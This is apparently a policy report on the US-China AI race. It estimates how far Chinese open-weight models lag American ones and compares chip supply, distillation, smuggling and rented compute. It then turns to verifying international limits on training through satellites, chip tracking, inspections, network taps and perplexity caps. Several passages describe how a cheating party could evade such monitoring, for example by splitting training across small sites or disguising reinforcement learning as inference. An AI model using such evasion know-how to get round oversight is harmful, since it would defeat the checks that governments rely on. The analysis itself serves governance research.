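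Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day and drops when the next model comes out. The previous version, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. If no other open model beat it before November, the lag reached about 195 days the day before K3.1 Pro came out, then fell to two months with its release.

Estimates of the average lag are steadier. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, found that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. The lag is longer in hacking, where a lead may matter most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven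 months by comparing the best open model for hacking, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American labs' overall lead at six to nine months.

Developers' own comparisons are less useful. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that Kimi K3 was comparable to the best American models. By Raschka's measure, however, it was three months behind.

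Except for Wang's estimate and Moonshot's claim, these figures compare open models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with America. Anthropic notes that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary, so the figures may overstate China's lag. American labs hold models back too. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and Parrack mentions that OpenAI cancelled a release in September over safety concerns. In November, Amodei said that Anthropic would not put new frontier models on general release until its filters against misuse improved. If other American labs do the same, China could seem to catch up on public tests while falling further behind.

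### The gap in computing power

The most quoted figures on chips come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. In his high case, Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic repeats these high-case numbers as a forecast. They assume that Huawei makes two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, twice as many as in McGuire's median case. In the median case, Huawei produces under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

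Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's chips will provide just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, though from different assumptions. It expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei, equal to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and 5.9 million from Nvidia, equal to 23 million H100s. The H100, a 2022 chip, serves as a common unit. These figures are based on rated speeds, and Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider.

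Huawei's worst shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Only about 240,000 of its 2026 chips use the Chinese-made kind. Half use slower memory, and most of the rest use foreign memory, largely from stocks that Chinese firms built up before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch expects those stocks to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

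The gap between the largest data centres is similar. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. Their range is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They judged the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment in satellite photographs, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

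Neither comparison gives the ratio between the two countries. China has other chipmakers and uses many Nvidia chips, while Google and Amazon add to the American total.

| American advantage | What the estimate compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 | Total compute capacity | Freedom Frequency |
| 9 to 1 | Total AI compute | Parrack |
| 11 to 1 | Total AI compute, if Washington tightens its restrictions | Anthropic, citing a study |
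| 14 to 1 | Colossus 2 and Horinger | Cottier and Bye |
| About 25 to 1 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | Epoch AI |

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated an American advantage of 21 to 49 times in chips made in 2026, assuming that China got none through exports or smuggling. The range is wide because Nvidia's newer chips are much faster at less precise arithmetic, so the estimate depends on the precision at which speed is measured. Much of the difference between that estimate and today's ratio of seven or nine to one presumably comes from the foreign chips that Chinese companies already use.

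The American advantage in chips is therefore large, but it has produced a lead of only a few months in public models. One reason is that the chips are divided among American labs. Parrack puts a leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5 to one. Another reason is that Chinese labs get much of what they need from America.

### How the lead shrinks

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). According to Anthropic, labs do this by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its access controls, then collecting a model's answers in bulk to train their own models.

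In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. They have a point, since developers everywhere distill their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation isn't itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict distilling their models to build competing ones. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an American official said the US government saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

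Distillation can keep a lab close to the leader but is unlikely to put it ahead, because it requires a better model to copy. It also takes chips, and Anthropic thinks a lab with too few can't do it effectively. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't access, so American labs could protect their lead by releasing less, but they would lose some of the revenue that pays for their chips.

Some chips are smuggled into China. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers there. At Epoch's price of about $40,000 each, that money would have bought 62,500 of Nvidia's B300 chips, equivalent to about 156,000 H100s by Cottier and Bye's conversion. That is nearly twice what Horinger has. The true number is lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and these may have held older chips, but even half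 as many would fill one of China's largest AI data centres.

Renting chips abroad has probably mattered more. American law long covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could legally train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asia. The Russian trade publication ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, put the computing power that China rents abroad at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei's entire output for that year.

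China could erase an American lead overnight by stealing model weights. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal or copy its way to the frontier. But stealing a model would not give China the means to improve it quickly. China would also have fewer chips to run it on, so the United States could run many more copies.

Published research spreads more slowly, and each country learns from the other's. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and labs in both countries have built on it. Today the strongest open-weight model is Chinese, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind it by Raschka's count. American developers who want to study an open model near the frontier may therefore learn more from China's Moonshot than from Amazon.

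China's own chips could in time make the other routes unnecessary, though probably not this decade. Epoch estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. Nvidia would still make about seven times as much even if its production stopped growing after 2028. Quality is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

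### Closing the loopholes

The United States can lengthen its lead by closing these routes, but it hasn't done so consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a far better chip than any China could legally buy before. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Beijing's own import limits have since held sales back.

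Some analysts think Washington is pursuing the wrong goal. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that America should keep a fixed advantage instead of the largest possible one. It proposes selling China a capped number of chips of the same quality as China's own. This policy could still leave America well ahead, but only if officials knew how many chips China was making. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, only partly because of smuggling and poor enforcement.

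Rented chips were the hardest gap to close. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the House passed the Remote Access Security Act for a second time after an earlier version stalled in the Senate. Industry groups and foreign governments objected to giving Washington such broad power over an international service. The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

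*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its rented chips. If Moonshot were China's only frontier lab and began 64 days behind, a year without a new model would leave China about 14 months behind just before the next release. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu release models too, so China would fall that far behind only if all four labs slowed down together.

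Other forecasts are lower. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, both forecast a lag of up to nine months. Parekh starts from a lead of three to six months and argues that it could grow because Washington and the American labs moved against smuggling, renting and distillation together in November. By early December the rule on renting was about two weeks old, too new for its effect to show in any model. Chinese companies have found ways around earlier controls, and some may find ways around this one.

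### Does a small lead grow by itself?

Anthropic expects the United States to gain more than a few extra months of lead. It argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". If this is right, a small lead should grow without further government help.

Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as many chips as an equally capable rival might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. If such a lab starts four months ahead, its rival does as much research in the next year as the leader does in 6.3 months, so the lead grows by 5.7 months, to almost ten. After about 17 months, the lead passes a year, the bottom of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hopes for.

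American labs have had more chips for years, but their measured lead has grown much less than that advantage would suggest, if at all. In Raschka's figures, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. These are single models, and choosing others would give a different trend. The average gap reported by Epoch rose by one month between its two estimates. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. The record is too short to make that projection reliable, but it suggests a shrinking lead rather than one that compounds.

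This has two possible explanations. Extra chips may speed up research less than Parrack thinks, in which case tighter controls will slow China but the lead won't grow quickly. Or Chinese labs may be making up around five months of progress a year through copying, rented chips and their own ingenuity, in which case closing the loopholes could let the lead grow quickly, as Anthropic predicts. The evidence so far doesn't show which is right, but the rule on renting should help. If it works and the lag still stays at around four months, the first explanation will look much more likely.

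Progress might also speed up because AI does more of the research. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users.

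Suppose, generously, that agents did 46% of all research work instantly. The other 54% would take as long as before, so research would go 1.85 times as fast as without agents. A rival whose agents were still at the March level would work 1.3 times as fast. The leader's better agents would therefore give it a speed advantage of about 1.4 to one, enough to add between three and four months to its lead in a year. The real effect is probably smaller, since people have to check the agents' work and experiments still need chips. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs use American models as tools in their own research, so these labs share in the speed-up for as long as they have access.

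Finding new methods is harder for AI than carrying out known ones. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether AI can invent one.

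In autumn 2026, AI was doing a growing share of routine research, but there was little sign of the feedback loop that would make a four-month lead decisive. This evidence could be out of date within a year, because OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months.

Even a real acceleration needn't lengthen the lead in months. Suppose the Chinese labs follow the same path as the American ones, four months behind, and progress becomes three times as fast for both. China still gets each new capability four months after America, but those four months now contain as much progress as a year did before.

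### How long a lead, and for how long

For released models, the evidence supports an American lead of about four months in general ability and six or seven in hacking. Unreleased models could plausibly raise the overall lead to Wang's six to nine months. Trump's estimate of a year to 18 months would require a larger hidden lead than anyone has documented. If the November measures hold, a lead of nine months to a year seems possible by the end of 2027. A two-year lead would require the controls to work much better than earlier ones did, and chips to speed up research about as much as Parrack estimates.

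America's advantage in chips should last longest, probably until the end of the decade, unless Washington lets China buy the most advanced ones or a war in Taiwan stops the factories that make Nvidia's chips. America can therefore expect to stay ahead for several years, though on present evidence China will match a new American model within four to nine months. If America built AGI in January, a Chinese lab might well have it by the autumn.

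## What can monitoring detect?

A Chinese lab can probably match a new American model within four to nine months, so a warning that comes a year late is of little use to either government. The size of a hidden project mostly determines whether the warning comes in time. Satellites can find the biggest AI data centres without anyone's permission, but they can't reliably find small ones or show what any of them is computing. A government needs spies or the other side's help to learn what a data centre is computing.

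### The size of the target

In a well-run training cluster, one of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. Finishing a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days therefore takes about 290,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, so the site needs roughly 400 megawatts (MW). A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time needs only about 2,900 chips and 4 MW.

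The power figure agrees with estimates for real sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 MW, or 1.2 kW each before cooling. The chip count is less certain, because with lower-precision arithmetic a chip might manage 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for MIRI's 16-chip limit. The larger run would then need about 116,000 chips and 160 MW, which is still a very large site. At the slower rate used for the original chip count, that run would take about a year at Huawei's data centre in Horinger and about 25 days at Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

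The size that monitoring needs to detect depends on what the two countries have agreed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set strict limits on training compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A government could enforce the highest limit largely with satellites, but not the lowest, because just 2,900 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in ten days.

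### What a government can see alone

In arms control, *national technical means* are monitoring methods that need little or no access to the suspected country. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) applies the term to AI. Satellite photography is the most developed of these methods.

The clearest outward sign of an AI data centre is its cooling equipment, which Cottier and Bye used to estimate Horinger's power. At the site that OpenAI and Oracle use in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI identified the chillers from their rows of fans. It warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that a site's true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate. Thermal images may help with timing. Satellite Vu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, a sales page for such images, that they show when the cooling switches on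 and a finished building starts work.

The smaller a site is, the more it looks like an ordinary building. This table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's rounder figure of 1 kilowatt per chip and also shows how long each site would take to reach the lowest and highest proposed limits.

| Site, in H100 equivalents | Power | What shows outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
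| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, odd on so small a building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container | 10 months | 790 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 MW, based on a single image classifier that found every data centre in its sample above that size and missed the four below it. The largest of those four used only 3.2 MW, so the true limit could be somewhat lower, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than they publish. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the sample. If a state tried seriously to hide a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult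 to hide.

There is also much less public information about China than about the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026, and it confirms many of the American ones with building permits and company documents as well as photographs. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map that draws on Epoch's data, shows 86 sites, but only three are in China, which Globaia attributes to the limits of open sources. American agencies certainly have better satellites than Epoch does, but they mostly can't read Chinese building permits, while the Chinese government can read American ones.

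Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most businesses. But cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and a foreign government would have to get the records from the utility or steal them. There are also many sites to check. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

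Chip sales and customs data can help trace chips regardless of the size of the building that houses them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips that performed like H100s would be enough for three runs of 10²⁷ FLOP at once. The missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners, but sales records alone can't confirm that.

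Cloud companies have records of how many chips each customer rents and for how long. These records are particularly useful for watching Chinese labs that rent chips abroad. But they don't show what the customer trained, and they don't cover chips that a company runs in its own buildings.

Interception, hacking and human sources could reveal almost anything, including a project's purpose. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, doubt that spying could give one state reliable, continuous knowledge of what runs in a rival's data centres. A government may also not want to share evidence it got by spying, which makes it hard to persuade other countries that a rival has cheated.

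A defector can be more useful than a satellite, particularly for detecting a small site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about a project. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 92% for a group of 500 and 10% for a group of 20. The actual chances may be lower, because whoever runs a secret project will choose people for loyalty and watch them.

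### What the other side's help adds

Washington can learn from all this that China has a data centre with 100,000 chips, but can rarely tell whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining job into two tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the operator described its declared computing accurately, and that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centres.

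One proposal uses six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle verify compliance with an agreement by itself, so anyone cheating would have to evade all six.

The times in the next table assume that governments start serious work. They come mainly from Harack and colleagues and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

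| Method | What it can prove | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and sites | What each owner claims to have | Under a year |
| Inspection | The declared chips are where they should be | Now |
| Location checks by the chips | Roughly where a chip is | Two to three years |
| Re-running samples of training | A declared run happened as described | A few years |
| Network taps | What data passed between machines | Months to build a device, longer to install it everywhere |
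| Secure add-on processors | Which programs a chip ran | About three years |
| New security features inside chips | The same, in more detail | Several years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whatever the staff know and will tell | Now |

### Counting the chips

An agreement would start with each country declaring its AI chips, their owners and their locations. Any undeclared chip would then be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to show what it was computing. The declaration alone would not prove that a country was complying.

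Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction of them hold AI chips. But fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Inspectors at these sites could record each new chip and follow it to its destination. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. However, the records would omit the millions of chips sold before inspections began, including any that had already gone missing.

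Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and check serial numbers, much as nuclear inspectors check declared material. They don't have to check every chip. If a company has secretly moved 5% of its chips elsewhere, a random check of 100 serial numbers has a 99.4% chance of including at least one that is missing. If it has moved 1%, the chance is only 63%, and inspectors need to check about 300 numbers to reach 95%. Even 1% of a cluster of 290,000 chips is 2,900, enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

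*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as ready to deploy now. The main drawback of inspection is the labour it takes. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits, and countries could reduce the work by moving their chips into fewer buildings.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds must come from a device less than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity, but anyone who extracted the key could have a different device answer in its place. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a capable state with physical access to the chip. Even a perfect location check would only confirm that a chip is where its owner said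 it was, so a Chinese chip in a declared Chinese data centre would pass whatever it was training.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check training in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model built by DeepMind). Chips would now and then save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep enough records to explain every snapshot. Inspectors could then test the explanation by repeating part of the work. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, works in a similar way:

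1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the weights at the start and end, and a record of the data it used.
2. It gives the verifier a hash of these records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed them afterwards.
3. Only then does the verifier choose some segments at random, so the developer can't prepare just those.
4. The verifier loads the starting weights, repeats the segment with the same data, and compares the result with the saved one.

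Results differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips working in parallel don't always round numbers in the same order. They differ much more if the developer invented the segment or trained it on other data.

This proves that a declared run took place, but not that it was the only one. To check for others, the verifier has to add up the chip time that all the declared work should have taken and compare it with the time available. Suppose inspectors can account for 95% of the chip time on the 290,000-chip cluster over 100 days. The other 5% is enough for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 50 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The operator will attribute the whole gap to breakdowns and idle time, which will account for some of it.

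The verifier also needs a place to repeat the work. No lab will hand its weights and code to a foreign government, so Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard together, and that releases only the verdict. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Cryptographic proofs might one day replace this infrastructure by showing that a computation followed the rules without revealing the data, but *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as needing too much computation for routine use on large models.

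Network taps are devices that copy the data passing between machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches one that would record all traffic in and out of a cluster for later checks, without either side having to trust the other's processors. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) says that taps must intercept all or almost all communication to work, so inspectors would also have to look for channels that bypass the taps.

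A cruder device might be easier to build. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions means sending out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to everything else. A slow link of one megabyte a second could carry about 200,000 words of text each second. But if the groups together trained a model with 100 billion parameters and exchanged two bytes for each parameter, one update would take more than two days, and a training run has many thousands of updates.

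With the slow link, inspectors never need to see any code. But researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, and one group of 128 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in seven or eight months.

Power meters could provide a further check. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) reported that software could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy by measuring the electric current that a chip draws. The accuracy held for families of models that were new to the software. This is promising, but most alarms could still be false if secret training is rare. If one job in 1,000 is secret training and the error rate is 3% for every kind of job, the software will raise about 3,100 alarms in 100,000 jobs, and only 97 of them will be real. A cheating operator will also try to make one kind of work look like another. The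 paper discusses the alternative of recording the pattern of each permitted job and investigating everything that doesn't match, but nobody yet knows how stable or distinctive those patterns are.

Secure hardware could in theory make most of this unnecessary. Some chips already have "confidential computing", which lets outsiders confirm which program is running without seeing the data. Better versions could keep a signed log of everything a chip did. Baker and colleagues think this approach would give the clearest view, but it has severe security problems, because the verifier has to trust whoever made the chip. Harack and colleagues say nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it. China would hardly rely on a security feature designed by Nvidia, or the United States on one designed by Huawei.

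The add-on version puts a simpler processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. Older factories can make this processor, so both countries could inspect its design and perhaps manufacture it together. Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to add to existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

If these methods can't establish what a cluster is doing, inspectors have one reliable remedy, which is to turn off the power and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider declared chips a manageable problem because of this remedy. But every dispute would leave the operator with an idle data centre, so better methods matter mainly because they let permitted work continue.

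### Asking the people

Interviews require no new technology. Inspectors could question engineers separately and look for contradictory accounts, or for people whose recent work nobody can explain. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. MIRI estimates there would be at most tens of thousands of people to question.

Interviews may uncover a hidden site that no sensor would find, but nobody knows how well they would work on staff whom a government has coached or threatened. Lie detectors won't solve this, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening, even though the CIA requires them for its employees. Baker and colleagues therefore rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as simple and available but of unclear effectiveness.

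### How ready is the whole system?

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules about computing in data centres today, but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of detailed rules about AI in weapons, which are mobile and secret. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but think states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

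These estimates count years of effort rather than calendar years. Scher and Thiergart published theirs in November 2024, and two years later the network tap described above was still a schematic design and the power-meter study still listed basic open questions. If the United States and China signed an agreement in early 2027, they would have to begin with registers, inspectors, cameras and interviews. These could verify that declared chips were present or switched off, but they would be much worse at verifying that a working cluster wasn't also being used for undeclared training.

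### Small sites and falling requirements

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is hard to hide from satellites only if it happens in one place. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to train across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Such a run could then be split across 100 sites of 4 MW, each below the size that satellites reliably detect. The operator would still have to obtain 290,000 chips, connect 100 buildings and keep 100 sets of staff quiet, so splitting the work makes it harder to see from space but easier to discover in other ways. This is another reason to track chips instead of buildings.

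Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, as an estimate cited in MIRI's draft treaty suggests, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP and 400 MW today will need only 10 MW in just under three and a half years. More efficient chips would shorten that time. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will have 4.5 times as much computing power but use only 1.7 times as much electricity. If power per unit of compute falls that quickly everywhere, the same model would need less than 10 MW in a little over two years.

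Satellites may be able to detect a secret attempt to build AI as capable as today's frontier models, but not one to build equally capable AI in 2029. A verification system based on tracking chips would remain effective for longer, but it would have to account for smaller and smaller numbers of chips, and more people would be able to break the rules each year.

### Training that looks like ordinary use

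Most proposed limits concern the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. This is inference, the same process used to serve customers, so a data centre that generates practice solutions to programming problems looks much like one that generates code for customers.

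This weakens several methods above. A slow network link can still carry the finished attempts, which are mostly text, to a smaller site that updates the model. A sensor that distinguishes training from inference may correctly label most of the work as inference without detecting that it is part of training. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for this later training, a tenth of their main limit, but inspectors could hardly enforce it without access to some of the data or code.

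Inference can also be dangerous in itself. A country that keeps to a cap on training could still run 100,000 copies of an existing model as AI researchers. To rule that out, people or software would have to check what the copies were working on, which means examining private conversations and trade secrets.

### Research that needs very few chips

Limits on research are the hardest to verify. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 chips without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could find all clusters this small.

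The other half needed more, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A secret group could therefore invent methods on a few chips but would struggle to find out which ones work at large scale. Scher also expects that a legal ban would scare off most people and investors, cutting the effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. He calls this estimate speculative.

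His paper lists 28 ways to verify or support such a ban. Full-time auditors could work inside the leading labs, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Developers could register their research plans in advance, and an AI could read all their code and report only suspected violations. Both governments would then have to trust the AI and make sure it saw all the code.

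As AI takes over more of the research, interviews and whistleblowers will become less useful, because a project could make progress with very few people. Developers can easily copy AI systems that do research, and small systems may run on ordinary computers. But constant surveillance of these systems raises fewer of the serious legal and moral objections that apply to constant surveillance of human scientists.

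### A limit on perplexity

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, governments or labs could limit something closer to ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one) in a passage. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI tests its models on its own private code, which it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at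 about 0.76. Between those two losses, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rises from about 37% to 47%.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). He wants labs to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete goal. They would then set the next limit. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal, in which labs would need safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

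A limit on perplexity is attractive because developers can't use better algorithms to get around it. Better algorithms can let them build an equally capable model while staying under a compute cap, but the model's perplexity will be just as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a researcher who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason, and agrees that it is a good candidate for one measure among several.

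Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's own figures on 4 December and raised two main objections. One is that the labs' numbers aren't comparable, because each lab tests on its own code. Davidmanheim points out that the numbers are also hard to compare because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, a loss of 0.75 per token for the first equals 0.50 for the second. The second model would then seem to have passed the limit long ago.

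This problem looks fixable. Labs could report loss per character instead of per token, and outside evaluators could test every model on the same text. The text would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

Kaplan's more serious objection is that if labs agree to cap the first stage of training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path", according to Anthropic's post. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The whole difference arose after the stage that perplexity measures, so the cap could miss gains of this size. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover the later stages, but he would then need a good test of general ability, which he hoped perplexity would provide.

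A perplexity limit agreed between countries would also need a way to check compliance. The Rupture Brief found no outside verifier in either OpenAI proposal, whereas Kaplan suggested placing evaluators inside the labs. Anyone can measure the perplexity of a model if its developer publishes the weights from the first stage of training. To check a secret model, a foreign inspector would need access to those weights and some proof that they belonged to the lab's best model, not a weaker one kept for inspections.

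## Does accepting monitoring cost a country its lead?

To confirm that a lab was showing its best model, an inspector would need access to the lab's most valuable property. A government can therefore fear monitoring even if it has nothing to hide. Testing by its own agencies reveals nothing to the rival and takes little time. Foreign inspectors could do more damage to a country's lead. A binding cap could eliminate the leader's whole lead or none of it, depending on how the treaty defines the cap.

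### Proof and secrecy

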